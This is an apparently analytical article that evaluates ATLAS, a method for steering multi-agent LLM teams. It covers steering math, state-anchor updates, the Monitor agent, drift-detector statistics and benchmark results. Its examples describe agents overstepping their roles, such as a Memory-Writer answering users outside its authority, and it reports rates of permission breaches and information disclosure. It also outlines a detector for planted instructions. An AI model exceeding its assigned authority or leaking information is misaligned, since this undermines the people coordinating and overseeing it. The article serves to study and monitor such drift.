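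A second version of the theorem applies when the steering strength grows gradually from zero. For each unit of strength, the score then rises at a rate of twice the spectral variance, which is Pramanik and colleagues' term for the variance of the eigenvalues under the same shares. The spectral variance is 0.139 at the start of the example, so a strength of 0.15 should raise the score by about 2 × 0.139 × 0.15 = 0.042, which is close to the exact figure.

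The variance is zero if the whole hidden state lies along directions with the same eigenvalue, and then steering doesn't change the score. A hidden state that lies entirely in directions common to all three anchors becomes 15% longer but keeps its direction. One with no anchor component doesn't change, because *Kh* is zero. This is unlikely, since even a randomly chosen hidden state would have a small anchor component. But ATLAS can only amplify the component that is already there, so its push is weaker for agents that have drifted further. If the three anchors coincided, the added vector would be 12% as long as the hidden state at a similarity of 0.81 and 6% at 0.43. Activation addition instead adds a vector that doesn't depend on how much of the direction is already present.

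The theorem holds for any set of anchors, even if the kernel comes from random directions or the wrong agent's job description, because it concerns the score and not the quality of the anchors. It also applies only at the layer where ATLAS intervenes. Eighteen more layers of Qwen3-8B process the hidden state before the model chooses a token, and the theorem does not cover how those layers transform the change.

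Other research suggests that a better score does not necessarily mean better behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for detecting a concept with directions for changing it, using three models, including Qwen3.5-9B. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A detector can use any feature that accompanies a concept, even one that has little influence on the output.

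The best steering directions were closer to the difference between the average hidden states of two contrasting sets of texts. ATLAS's anchors involve no such contrast, so they may contain directions that a Planner's job description shares with every other job description. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a more direct failure: a model's medical errors were detectable in its hidden states, but adding a fixed direction did not correct them. This result does not apply directly to ATLAS, because ATLAS recomputes its kernel during the job, but it shows why tests of the agents' actual performance are necessary.

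### Updating the state anchor

The task and role anchors normally stay the same throughout a job, while the state anchor changes after every turn. The update begins by multiplying the importance of each existing state direction by 0.95. The software then averages the steered hidden states of all the tokens in the agent's message. If this average is *m*, the part of it that lies outside the state anchor is

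*r* = (*I* − *VV*ᵀ) *m*

The novelty ν is the share of the squared length that is outside:

ν = ‖*r*‖² / ‖*m*‖²

If ν is 0.10 or less, ATLAS treats the message as restating what the anchor already contains. Otherwise it rescales *r* to length 1 and adds it to the anchor as a new direction with an importance of 1. Suppose the state anchor is the flat plane from the earlier example and the average is (2, 3, 6). The part outside the plane is (0, 0, 6), so the novelty is 36/49, or about 0.73, and ATLAS adds the direction (0, 0, 1).

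The anchor holds at most 30 directions. When it would exceed that limit, the software drops the least important direction. Every five turns, the software also restores the right angles between the directions, which rounding errors can disturb.

The full set of default settings is short:

| Setting | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Share of the squared lengths that an anchor must cover | 0.90 |
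| α | Steering strength | 0.15 |
| ξ | Largest permitted growth of any component | 0.15 |
| γ | Factor by which state directions fade each turn | 0.95 |
| ρ | Novelty above which a turn adds a direction | 0.10 |
| β₀ | Importance of a new direction | 1.0 |
| *k*ₘₐₓ | Maximum number of state directions | 30 |
| Δ | Turns between restorations of the right angles | 5 |

Pramanik and colleagues chose α, γ, ρ and β₀ by trying three or four values of each on conversations kept separate from the tests.

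Another theorem limits how much one new direction can change the kernel. With a state weight of 1/3, no eigenvalue can move by more than 1/3, and the sum of all eigenvalues rises by exactly 1/3. This prevents a single message from dominating the kernel, whether or not it is correct.

How ATLAS handles a changed objective is less clear. Pramanik and colleagues describe the task anchor as fixed, but in one experiment they switch off a step that updates the anchor after the objective changes. Their published algorithm omits this step, and they do not explain how the software recognises a new objective.

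### How the state anchor forgets

A direction's importance fades by 5% per turn, so it halves in about 14 turns and falls to about 5% of its original value after 60 (0.95⁶⁰). For a direction that belongs only to the state anchor, the multiplier falls from 1.05 to about 1.002 over those 60 turns, so steering barely amplifies it by the end. All directions fade at the same rate, whether or not the information behind them is still true.

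The Planner's use of an old budget at turn 47, after the team had replaced it at turn 35, shows why this can be a problem. Suppose the team had set the old budget at turn 20 and a still-valid deadline at turn 1, and that each fact had its own direction. By turn 47, the new budget would have an importance of 0.54, the old budget 0.25 and the deadline 0.09. The new budget would correctly rank first, but the old one would have more than twice the importance of the valid deadline.

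Restating the deadline would not restore the old direction's importance. If a message only repeats what the anchor already contains, its novelty is low and ATLAS adds nothing. If the message also contains something new, ATLAS adds only the new part. The old direction can return at full strength only after ATLAS has dropped it, because the same information then counts as new.

The method in *A Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition Algorithm for Low Rank Matrices* (2017), a standard way to update an SVD, begins as ATLAS does, by finding the part of a new vector that lies outside the existing directions. Unlike ATLAS, it then recomputes the importance of all the directions together, so a direction that keeps appearing in the data keeps a high value.

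Memory systems that store facts as text handle forgetting in other ways. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes between forgetting by age, by frequency of use and by importance. ATLAS forgets by age alone, because every new direction starts with the same importance and fades at the same rate. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) presents a system in which ordinary facts fade at almost the same rate as ATLAS's directions, but basic facts about the user don't fade. Each time the system retrieves a fact, the fact's weight returns to 1 and fades more slowly from then on. A fact that the system never retrieves leaves the working memory after 46 turns, while one that it has retrieved ten times lasts for 206. By default, the system ignores these weights when it ranks facts, so this difference in design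 isn't evidence of better results.

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) distinguishes facts that newer ones have replaced from facts that are merely irrelevant to the current question. When two entries fill the same slot, such as a project's budget, the paper's system marks the older one as superseded and links it to its replacement. ATLAS uses directions instead of slots. Each direction represents whatever was new in an entire message, and the state anchor can't mark one direction as the replacement for another. A message that changes only a figure might even resemble the old one so closely that ATLAS treats it as a restatement.

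The team's separate written record limits the consequences, because a fact that fades from the state anchor remains available there.

### What counts as new?

The pilot study suggests that most turns would pass the novelty threshold. A novelty of 0.10 corresponds to a cosine similarity of √0.90, or about 0.95, with the state anchor. The average similarity was 0.79 on coherent turns, which implies a novelty of 1 − 0.79² ≈ 0.38, and 0.44 on drifted turns, which implies a novelty of about 0.81.

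This estimate assumes that the pilot's similarities also apply to the averages that ATLAS uses in its update. They may not, because averaging over a message cancels out some of the differences between its tokens and could bring the result closer to the anchor. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which averages that included the first token of a text had a similarity of almost 1 for any pair of words, even random ones. ATLAS averages only the tokens of the agent's message, which normally come after the instructions and the history, so it should avoid this particular problem. The estimate also assumes a fixed anchor, but the state anchor grows towards 30 directions. As it grows, it covers more of the space, so later messages should look less new.

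If most turns added a direction, the limit of 30 would matter more than the gradual fading. The anchor would hold roughly the last 30 messages, and the initial facts would be gone by about turn 30 unless later messages repeated them. If a team of twelve agents contributed equally, the anchor would hold only two or three messages from each.

ATLAS derives new directions from the agents' messages, and the published algorithm does not check whether a message is correct before adding a direction for it. When the Memory-Writer starts answering users' questions at turn 47, that message's hidden states are likely to differ from the state anchor, so ATLAS would probably add a direction for them. That direction would start with an importance of 1, higher than that of any correct fact from earlier turns. It would also receive as much support from the kernel as a direction that belongs only to the assigned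 task. If the other agents use the same state anchor, steering would push them slightly towards the Memory-Writer's mistake. The fixed task and role anchors would still favour the original assignment, and the drifted direction would eventually fade unless later drifted messages kept adding more.

This also makes rising alignment harder to interpret. Similarity with the state anchor can increase because the agent moves towards the anchor or because the anchor moves towards the agent. Pramanik and colleagues do not say whether they measured the 0.31 improvement against the initial or the updated anchor. Comparing the agent's state with the initial anchor, or with one newly computed from the written record, would distinguish between the two explanations.

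When a team's agents run on different models, each agent's anchors exist only in its own model's hidden states, and ATLAS does not transfer directions between models. The mixed team that Pramanik and colleagues tested has twelve agents on six models, and only the Critic runs on Mistral 7B. The published update adds directions from the hidden states of the agent that wrote the message, so only the Critic's own messages could update its state anchor. Information from the other eleven agents would reach the Critic as text but would not enter its state anchor directly.

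## Does ATLAS work the way the announcement describes?

As the announcement says, ATLAS corrects a model while the model is writing and needs no retraining. But unlike the system described there, it steers every token, whether or not the agent has drifted, and it strengthens the directions related to the task instead of removing unrelated ones.

### Does it act only when an agent drifts?

The University of Florida says ATLAS detects when a model starts to drift and redirects it. If the agent is still acting as a doctor, Jha says, "ATLAS doesn't do anything."

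The algorithm that Pramanik and colleagues published has no step that switches steering on when an agent drifts. Steering runs for every agent, on every token of every turn. The algorithm's three tests all concern the state anchor. They check whether a message is new enough to add a direction, whether the anchor has exceeded its limit of 30 directions, and whether it is time to restore the right angles between the directions. The algorithm doesn't calculate the coherence score, which could show whether an agent had drifted. The researchers use that score to analyse the method, and they use the 0.55 alignment threshold to measure drift, not to switch steering on.

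The adjustment does vary with the agent's condition, but the added vector is longer for agents that are on task. The following figures are our own. They apply the paper's formula to the simplest case, in which the three anchors coincide and steering multiplies everything inside them by 1.15:

| | Average drifted turn | Average coherent turn | Almost perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment before steering | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
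| Length of the added vector, relative to the hidden state | 6% | 12% | 15% |
| Change in the hidden state's direction | 3.2° | 3.7° | 1.0° |
| Rise in alignment | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| Rise in coherence score | 0.046 | 0.060 | 0.005 |

The vector ATLAS adds is about twice as long on the coherent turn as on the drifted one. But part of it only lengthens the hidden state, which has little effect on later layers, so the change in direction is a fairer comparison. That change is almost the same on both turns. Alignment rises slightly more on the drifted turn, and the coherence score slightly more on the coherent one.

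The last column best supports Jha's description, but only for hidden states that are already almost perfectly aligned. Steering hardly rotates these, so ATLAS would leave a perfect doctor nearly alone without needing a trigger. The coherent turns in the pilot study had an average alignment of only 0.81. In this simple case, steering rotates a hidden state most, by 4.0 degrees, when its alignment is about 0.68, so it rotates the hidden state of an ordinary coherent turn by nearly that much.

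The algorithm is closer to Jha's other analogy, an internal compass that "continually reinforces" the agent's mission, responsibility and current facts. Constant steering could be a reasonable design, since it can't miss the moment when drift begins. But if the steering does harm, for example because a role description is badly written, it also harms turns that needed no correction.

### What does the Monitor agent do?

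Each team that Pramanik and colleagues tested does include a drift detector, an agent called the Monitor, but it is separate from the steering. After every turn, the Monitor checks whether the active agent has kept to its role, the current task and the latest facts. If not, it alerts the Coordinator before the team commits to its next action. The Coordinator can then have the work verified again or ask for a new plan.

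Suppose the Memory-Writer starts answering the user's questions. The Monitor should notice that this is outside the Memory-Writer's authority and alert the Coordinator, which could pass the questions to the Executor. The alert would not change how strongly ATLAS steers the Memory-Writer on its next turn. The Monitor can't edit the shared record or write the final answer, and nothing in the paper suggests it reads hidden states.

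The Monitor therefore checks an agent's output afterwards, which is the approach the University of Florida contrasts with ATLAS. Pramanik and colleagues used the same Monitor procedure in the teams they compared with ATLAS, so it can't explain why ATLAS scored higher than those teams did. Still, removing the Monitor lowered ATLAS's score by more than removing the steering did.

The experiment's software logged every drift alert, but the paper doesn't include the number of alerts or the share that were correct, so readers can't tell how well the Monitor detects drift.

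### Does it take out the "1% race car driver"?

In the MRI analogy, ATLAS compares an old scan with a new one and calculates the smallest set of changes that would restore the doctor. The method itself has only the anchors, not an old scan of the agent working properly, and it never subtracts one scan from another.

*Get my drift?* (2024) describes a method much closer to the analogy. The researchers record a model's hidden states after it has read only the user's task, and again after it has read further text that may contain a planted instruction. They then train classifiers to detect such instructions from the difference between the two recordings. The method detects drift but doesn't correct it, and it is designed to catch a sudden diversion by someone else's instruction, whereas Jha's doctor loses the role gradually.

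A calculation shows what ATLAS would do to an agent that is 99% doctor and 1% driver. Suppose that 99% of a hidden state's squared length lies along directions common to all three anchors, and 1% along a racing direction outside them. ATLAS multiplies the medical part by 1.15 and leaves the racing part as it is. The racing share falls from 1% to

1 / (99 × 1.15² + 1) ≈ 0.76%

If an earlier message had already added the racing direction to the state anchor at full importance, ATLAS would also amplify that part by 5%, and the racing share would fall only to 0.84%.

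Subtracting the racing part is the smallest change that removes the driver completely. That part is 10% as long as the hidden state, because √0.01 = 0.1. ATLAS instead makes a larger change, adding a vector 15% as long as the hidden state, but about three quarters of the racing share remains.

ATLAS's steering strength is fixed before the agents start. Jha is right that the intervention is small, but ATLAS doesn't search for the smallest sufficient change or set the strength according to how much correction the agent needs.

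Subtracting everything outside the anchors would probably remove much that the model needs in order to write, such as grammar and the next few words. Even on an average coherent turn, about a third of the squared length would lie outside the anchors in the simple case above (1 − 0.81² ≈ 0.34). ATLAS only has descriptions of what the agent should be doing, so it can't distinguish racing from grammar. Strengthening the wanted directions is safer, but it can only dilute the unwanted ones.

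### Does it slow the model down?

ATLAS doesn't change the model's weights, so the claim that it needs no retraining is correct. Before the agents start, an operator still has to choose a layer and a steering strength for each new model, but that is far less work than retraining.

The claim about speed is harder to assess because the University of Florida words it in different ways. It says in one place that ATLAS adds no "significant computing demands" and in another that it uses no extra computing resources. The paper supports the first version, since ATLAS's extra matrix calculations take less than 2% of the running time, or less than 0.35 seconds of an average 17.5-second episode.

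The complete system costs much more than a single agent. Pramanik and colleagues measured tokens, model calls and time for teams of twelve agents running on Qwen3-8B, using a benchmark of questions about long group conversations. The last column is our own division:

| System | Tokens per episode | Model calls | Seconds | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28,400 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.20 |
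| Team with prompts only | 84,700 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 1.42 |
| Team with SEA, another steering method | 91,200 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 1.56 |
| Team with ATLAS | 96,800 | 12.4 | 17.5 | 1.41 |
| Team with RAG-Mem, a searchable memory | 107,300 | 14.1 | 19.3 | 1.37 |
| Team with MemoryArena-Agent, a memory system | 112,600 | 15.4 | 20.8 | 1.35 |
| Team with A-MEM, a memory system that links its notes | 118,500 | 16.7 | 22.1 | 1.32 |

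A team with ATLAS uses 3.4 times as many tokens as a single agent and takes 4.2 times as long. Most of the increase comes from using a team, since even a team with only prompts takes 3.5 times as long as a single agent. ATLAS uses 18% fewer tokens and takes 21% less time than A-MEM.

The team with prompts only is the most useful comparison for the claim about speed, because it has the same twelve roles as ATLAS but no steering or structured memory. ATLAS takes 20% longer than that team, mainly because it makes two extra calls per episode, not because it writes more slowly. The time per call is almost identical, which fits the researchers' figure of less than 2%.

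Pramanik and colleagues attribute the savings over the memory systems to less replanning and better summaries. That is plausible, but they give no token count or running time for ATLAS with steering switched off, so readers can't separate the effect of steering from that of the rest of the system.

There is also no clear test of one agent with and without ATLAS. The researchers compared ATLAS teams of one to twelve agents, but the figures for a team of one match those for the ordinary single agent to the last decimal of every score, so they probably come from the same unsteered run. The smallest team with its own figures has three agents and uses 58,200 tokens per episode, 60% of what twelve agents use.

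The timed episodes were also short, averaging 12.4 calls, so each of the twelve agents ran about once. They are therefore weak evidence of how much time steering would add in total to a seven-day job like the one in Jha's example. The time needed to steer each token should stay about the same throughout such a job, however, because the task and role anchors keep their size and the state anchor can't grow beyond 30 directions.

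### What would a drift detector have to report?

To show that ATLAS can sense drift, the researchers would have to set an alarm threshold in advance, then report how much drift the alarm misses and how often it goes off when there is no drift. The turns in the pilot study already have alignment scores and labels, so the first estimates would not require new conversations.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives figures of this kind for a detector that reads hidden states. The agents in the study handled airline and retail customers, and some stopped before finishing the job without producing an error. The detector learns what is normal from successful runs only. Before each action, it measures how far the agent's hidden state is from the average of those runs, and it scores each run by the largest distance. The researchers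 set the threshold so that the detector flags 10% of successful runs.

This detector ranked a random failed run above a random successful one 78.7% of the time. A similar method that compared the text of the runs did so 55.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The result supports Jha's point that a model's internal state can reveal problems that its text doesn't. The detector's advantage was smaller for failures without a tool error, which it ranked above successful runs 62.4% of the time.

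Even so, most of the detector's alarms would be false if failures were rare. When 5% of runs fail, only a quarter of flagged runs are real failures, and when 1% fail, only 6% are. These figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, it would catch about 32, miss 18 and raise 95 false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should help people decide which runs to review first.

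False alarms are a bigger problem for a detector that checks every turn. If it wrongly flagged 1% of healthy turns, and these errors were independent, a healthy run of 200 turns would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. A useful report would therefore give the false-alarm rate per run as well as per turn.

ATLAS is supposed to catch drift before it shows, so the timing of its alarm matters too. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) counts a signal as an early warning only if it comes before the fall in accuracy is detectable, keeps false alarms at the permitted rate, and does both across several models. The tests used 100-turn dialogues in which models had to keep track of information such as budgets and stock. When the models worked from the full history, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% after the first 20 turns. Meanwhile,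 the text of GPT-4o mini's repeated replies to the same question became slightly more alike, even though their final answers agreed less often.

None of the signals Şenol tested met the standard. One alarm monitored whether the steps of a model's reasoning contradicted each other. In dialogues where the questions became harder partway through, it went off in 11 of 18 for Llama 3 70B and 16 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. But it also went off in dialogues where the difficulty stayed the same, in 6 of 12 for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma. These signals came from the models' text, so a detector based on hidden states might do better.

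A convincing test also needs enough healthy runs. Şenol calculates that a detector that raises no false alarms in 12 healthy dialogues could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. By the same formula, showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 healthy dialogues without a false alarm.

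## Do teams of agents perform better with ATLAS?

In Pramanik and colleagues' tests, teams with ATLAS scored higher than every competing system on every benchmark. They usually beat the strongest competitor by four to seven points, and by about 11 or 12 on robot tasks where something went wrong partway through. However, most of the models were small and already old when the paper appeared, and the results on the two main benchmarks don't fit well with those the benchmarks' creators published.

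### The teams and their competitors

The researchers built three teams. The first has the ten agents described earlier, all running on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for any one token. The second has twelve agents on Qwen3-8B. It adds a Tool-Executor, the only member that may call outside software, and a Safety-Checker, which looks for breaches of permissions and leaks of information before the team commits to an action. The third has the same twelve roles but spreads them over six models:

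| Model | Agents |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Coordinator, Monitor |
| Qwen3-8B | Planner, Router (sends queries to outside sources), Tool-Executor |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Memory-Writer, Memory-Reader |
| Phi-4 (14 billion weights) | Executor, Summarizer |
| Gemma 2 9B | Verifier (checks results), Safety-Checker |
| Mistral 7B | Critic (checks plans) |

The main tests compare ATLAS with eight other systems. One is a single agent working alone. The other seven are teams with the same roles as the ATLAS team:

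| System | What it adds to the agents' basic instructions |
|---|---|
| Prompt-Only | Nothing |
| Struct-Role | A declaration of the sender's role, in a fixed format, in every message |
| RAG-Mem | A shared store of notes that agents can search by meaning, and regular summaries |
| A-MEM | Notes that link to one another and change as new ones arrive |
| MemoryArena-Agent | A lasting memory that agents update as they act and get feedback |
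| ActAdd | Steering by activation addition |
| SEA | Steering by Spectral Editing of Activations, another published method |

All systems had the same token budget and turn limit. Systems with a searchable memory retrieved ten entries at a time. The researchers ran each system three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

The comparisons with ActAdd and SEA are uneven because those methods steered only the Coordinator, the Executor and the Monitor, while ATLAS steered every agent. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that these results therefore don't show which steering method is better.

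Pramanik and colleagues partly created the strongest competitor, MemoryArena-Agent, themselves. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of test tasks, not a memory system. Pramanik and colleagues turned the benchmark's cycle of action, feedback and memory into a method for their own team of agents. They also adapted A-MEM to work with many agents, so ATLAS's lead depends partly on how well they built both competing systems.

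### Questions about a year of group chats

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced the main memory test, EverMemBench, in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*. It simulates a year of workplace chat at an invented company with 170 employees. There are five projects, each with about 10,000 messages, and 2,400 questions in three groups:

- Recall questions ask for a specific fact, such as how many days a task took.
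- Awareness questions ask the system to apply what it has read, for example by choosing the right software after a change in company policy.
- Profile questions ask how a particular person would write, or what they would recommend given their skills and job.

Pramanik and colleagues report the average of the three groups, in per cent:

| System | Ten agents, Llama 4 Scout | Twelve agents, Qwen3-8B | Twelve agents, six models |
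|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.8 | 36.6 | 32.7 |
| Prompt-Only | 39.7 | 41.3 | 37.3 |
| Struct-Role | 42.2 | 44.0 | 39.8 |
| ActAdd | 43.6 | 45.4 | 41.0 |
| SEA | 44.6 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| RAG-Mem | 44.9 | 46.6 | 42.5 |
| A-MEM | 46.7 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| MemoryArena-Agent | 47.5 | 49.3 | 45.0 |
| ATLAS | 52.2 | 54.1 | 49.2 |

ATLAS leads MemoryArena-Agent by 4.7, 4.8 and 4.2 points. The standard deviation between runs was about one point, so this variation is unlikely to explain the leads.

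In the Qwen3-8B column, replacing the single agent with a team that has only prompts adds 4.7 points, and giving that team A-MEM's memory adds another 7.1. ATLAS scores 5.7 points higher still. But ATLAS in this table includes its own memory and role instructions as well as steering, so the 5.7 points don't measure the effect of steering alone.

On the Qwen3-8B team, ATLAS beats MemoryArena-Agent by almost the same margin on every kind of question: 4.7 points on recall, 4.8 on awareness and 4.9 on profiles. Each group mixes three quite different tasks, and *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) warns that a single score can hide the differences between them. Pramanik and colleagues don't report a separate score for the task most relevant to ATLAS, which directly tests the use of outdated information with 268 questions about rules that have since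 changed.

### How do these scores compare with the benchmark's own?

Hu and colleagues also tested Llama 4 Scout, which makes a direct comparison possible. They gave the model a project's complete chat history and, in a second experiment, only the messages needed to answer each question. The group averages for their results in this table are our own calculation from their task scores:

| Test | Recall | Awareness | Profile | Average |
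|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, complete history (Hu and colleagues) | 26.5 | 57.4 | 36.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout, only the relevant messages (Hu and colleagues) | 55.9 | 93.7 | – | – |
| Single Llama 4 Scout agent (Pramanik and colleagues) | 41.2 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout team with ATLAS (Pramanik and colleagues) | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.8 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, complete history (Hu and colleagues) | 56.4 | 98.4 | 63.1 | 72.6 |

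The same model scored lowest on recall in one paper and highest on it in the other. The team of agents using ATLAS also scored higher on recall than Llama 4 Scout did when given exactly the messages it needed. A team might combine evidence better than one model can, but the single agent's results differ in the same way, so the two papers probably ran different tests.

Their descriptions of the test differ too. Pramanik and colleagues describe conversations of 50 to 200 turns, whereas an average project in the benchmark has 10,205 turns and 845,111 tokens. The Qwen3-8B team with ATLAS processed 96,800 tokens per episode, so it can't have read a whole project of that size in one episode.

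The scoring also seems to differ. In the original benchmark, a language model judges the recall answers, and the other two groups are multiple choice. Pramanik and colleagues say they required an exact match for recall and had GPT-4o judge the meaning of the other answers. They describe this as the benchmark's procedure.

ATLAS can still be compared with the other systems in the same paper, because they all took the same test. But its score of 54.1 can't be ranked against other published scores, which aren't always comparable with each other either. For example, *RippleMem* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 mini to judge open-ended answers, while *Propose, Verify, Commit* (2026) uses Kimi K3.

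If part of ATLAS's advantage comes from better memory, that part could shrink or disappear on a stronger model that can make good use of the complete history. Hu and colleagues tested four memory systems, none of which Pramanik and colleagues included. The best, MemOS, raised the average by 5.1 points for GPT-4.1 mini and by 2.3 for Llama 4 Scout. It lowered the average by 13.3 points for Gemini 3 Flash, which did better with the complete history than with the extracts that MemOS retrieved.

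### Larger models and smaller teams

Pramanik and colleagues tested one larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which has about nine times as many weights as Qwen3-8B. With the same twelve roles, ATLAS scored 61.0 on EverMemBench, MemoryArena-Agent 56.2 and A-MEM 55.3. ATLAS's lead over MemoryArena-Agent was 4.8 points, the same as on Qwen3-8B. But Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024 and belongs to an older generation than Qwen3-8B, so the result is better evidence about larger models than about newer ones.

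Switching to the larger model helped more than adding ATLAS did. MemoryArena-Agent gained 6.9 points from the switch and scored higher than the smaller model with ATLAS. An operator who can't afford a model that large would still have a reason to consider ATLAS.

The researchers also varied the number of agents on Qwen3-8B:

| Agents | EverMemBench average | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
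| 1 | 36.6 | – |
| 3 | 46.7 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 50.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 54.1 | 0.9 |

Three agents using ATLAS achieve 86% of the score of twelve agents using it. They beat twelve agents given only prompts, which scored 41.3, and roughly match twelve agents using RAG-Mem, which scored 46.6.

However, as noted earlier, the first row probably repeats the result of the ordinary single agent, without ATLAS. If so, the jump of 10.1 points combines the effects of adding two agents and adding ATLAS. The table doesn't show any benefit for a lone agent, such as the doctor in Jha's illustration. There are also no results for teams of three or five without ATLAS, so readers can't tell how much it helps small teams.

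### Advice for a user whose life changes

The second main benchmark, introduced in *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026), tests whether an assistant keeps up with changes in a user's life. A language model plays the user and mentions new circumstances in passing, and the assistant must later give advice that fits them. For example, the best activities for a user's bridge evenings depend on how many people now come and how old they are. Each question has four to seven possible answers, and the right one can change during the conversation.

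The conversation depends partly on what the assistant says, unlike a fixed chat history. When Cheng and colleagues tested assistants on conversations that another model had produced, the ranking of the memory systems changed.

With the Qwen3-8B team, ATLAS answered 60.1% of questions correctly, compared with 55.4% for MemoryArena-Agent, 53.8% for A-MEM and 40.7% for a single agent. The benchmark also assigns every wrong answer to one of three causes by testing the assistant directly on the facts behind the question. If the assistant answers all of these tests correctly, the error counts as a failure to use the facts. Otherwise, the benchmark checks whether the assistant could answer them at the point when it should have stored the facts. The error counts as a read failure if it could and a write failure if it couldn't.

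Expressed as numbers out of 1,000 answers, the results are:

| Outcome | A-MEM | ATLAS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 538 | 601 | +63 |
| Wrong because of a write failure | 167 | 114 | −53 |
| Wrong because of a read failure | 141 | 106 | −35 |
| Wrong despite knowing the facts | 154 | 179 | +25 |

ATLAS has 88 fewer write and read failures. In their place, it has 63 more correct answers and 25 more failures to use known facts. These are net changes, because the published figures don't track individual questions.

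The last row rises even though the team used facts about as well as before. With A-MEM, it had the necessary facts for 692 answers and got 538 of them right, or 77.7%. With ATLAS, it had them for 780 and got 601 right, or 77.1%. The whole improvement therefore comes from having the right facts more often, and Pramanik and colleagues explain the increase in a similar way. Although ATLAS steers the Executor, which writes the final answers, it did not make the Executor any better at using the information it receives.

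The paper's abstract gives the same changes relative to their starting points, as drops of up to 31.7% in write failures (from 16.7% to 11.4%) and up to 24.8% in read failures (from 14.1% to 10.6%).

This reading relies on the benchmark's definitions because those in the ATLAS paper's appendix don't fit its results. The appendix defines accuracy as a share of episodes and each failure rate as a share of turns, so the four figures would have no reason to add up to 100. But they add up to exactly 100 in 22 of the 27 rows, and to between 99.0 and 100.6 in the other five. Four of those five, including ATLAS's own row for the six-model team, are further from 100 than rounding would allow.

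The paper also reports a normalised memory score, which is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues calculate it as

memory score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (accuracy with perfect memory − accuracy from guessing)

This definition sets guessing at 0 and perfect memory at 1, so the memory score should rise clearly faster than accuracy. But from the single Qwen3-8B agent to the ATLAS team, accuracy rises by 19.4 points and the memory score by only 19.7. Pramanik and colleagues instead define the memory score as giving partial credit for correct steps. That should normally make it higher than accuracy, but the score is about three points lower. Accuracy is therefore the safer figure to use.

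As with EverMemBench, the scores look high next to the benchmark's own:

| Model and system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone (Cheng and colleagues) | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with A-MEM (Cheng and colleagues) | 37.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with Mem0 (Cheng and colleagues) | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone (Cheng and colleagues) | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-8B alone (Pramanik and colleagues) | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B team with A-MEM (Pramanik and colleagues) | 53.8% |
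| Qwen3-8B team with ATLAS (Pramanik and colleagues) | 60.1% |

Qwen3-8B is unlikely to beat a model of the same family with almost 30 times as many weights on the same test. The test's standard version has 20 simulated users, whereas Pramanik and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per system. They may have generated new users with easier questions or used different settings. Mem0's result also shows that A-MEM is not clearly the strongest memory system, and the ATLAS paper doesn't include Mem0.

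### Do the agents keep to their roles?

For the original problem of drift, the most direct results are four coordination measures. The researchers took them while the teams worked on EverMemBench. These are the figures for the Qwen3-8B team, with the best competitor for each measure:

| Measure | Best competitor | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Role consistency: agents stay within their authority | 83.8% (SEA) | 93.5% |
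| State freshness: turns that depend on shared facts use the latest version | 72.4% (MemoryArena-Agent) | 81.2% |
| Task-switch robustness: accuracy recovers within ten turns of a new objective | 0.77 (MemoryArena-Agent) | 0.87 |
| Drift area: time spent with alignment below 0.55 (lower is better) | 0.21 (MemoryArena-Agent) | 0.11 |

The most striking result is for role consistency. If the score is a share of turns, agents overstepped their roles in 6.5% of turns with ATLAS and 16.2% with SEA. The main text gives a larger gap because it uses MemoryArena-Agent, which scored 82.0%, as "the strongest baseline", although SEA scored higher in the paper's table.

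GPT-4o judged whether each agent had kept to its role. Two people checked 200 turns, and their consensus matched GPT-4o's verdict on 88.5% of them (kappa 0.76). The judge's error rate, about 11.5%, is therefore similar to the difference between ATLAS and SEA. If the errors affect both systems equally, the ranking should still be right, but the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

The drift area is weaker evidence than role consistency and state freshness, which concern what the agents do. It uses the same kind of anchors that ATLAS steers towards, as did the alignment score in the pilot study.

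It is also unclear how the researchers measured recovery from a new objective. EverMemBench consists of questions about existing conversations, so the team's own objective never changes, and the paper does not explain how they added such a change.

### Tools, permissions and robots

Three smaller tests cover tasks other than memory:

| Test and measure | Best competitor | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| ToolACE: chains of software calls with no mistakes | 54.3% (A-MEM) | 61.2% |
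| ALARA: tasks completed | 67.4% (ALARA-Scoped) | 72.3% |
| ALARA: turns that went beyond an agent's permissions | 9.3% (ALARA-Scoped) | 6.8% |
| ALARA: turns that disclosed too much information | 12.1% (ALARA-Scoped) | 9.1% |
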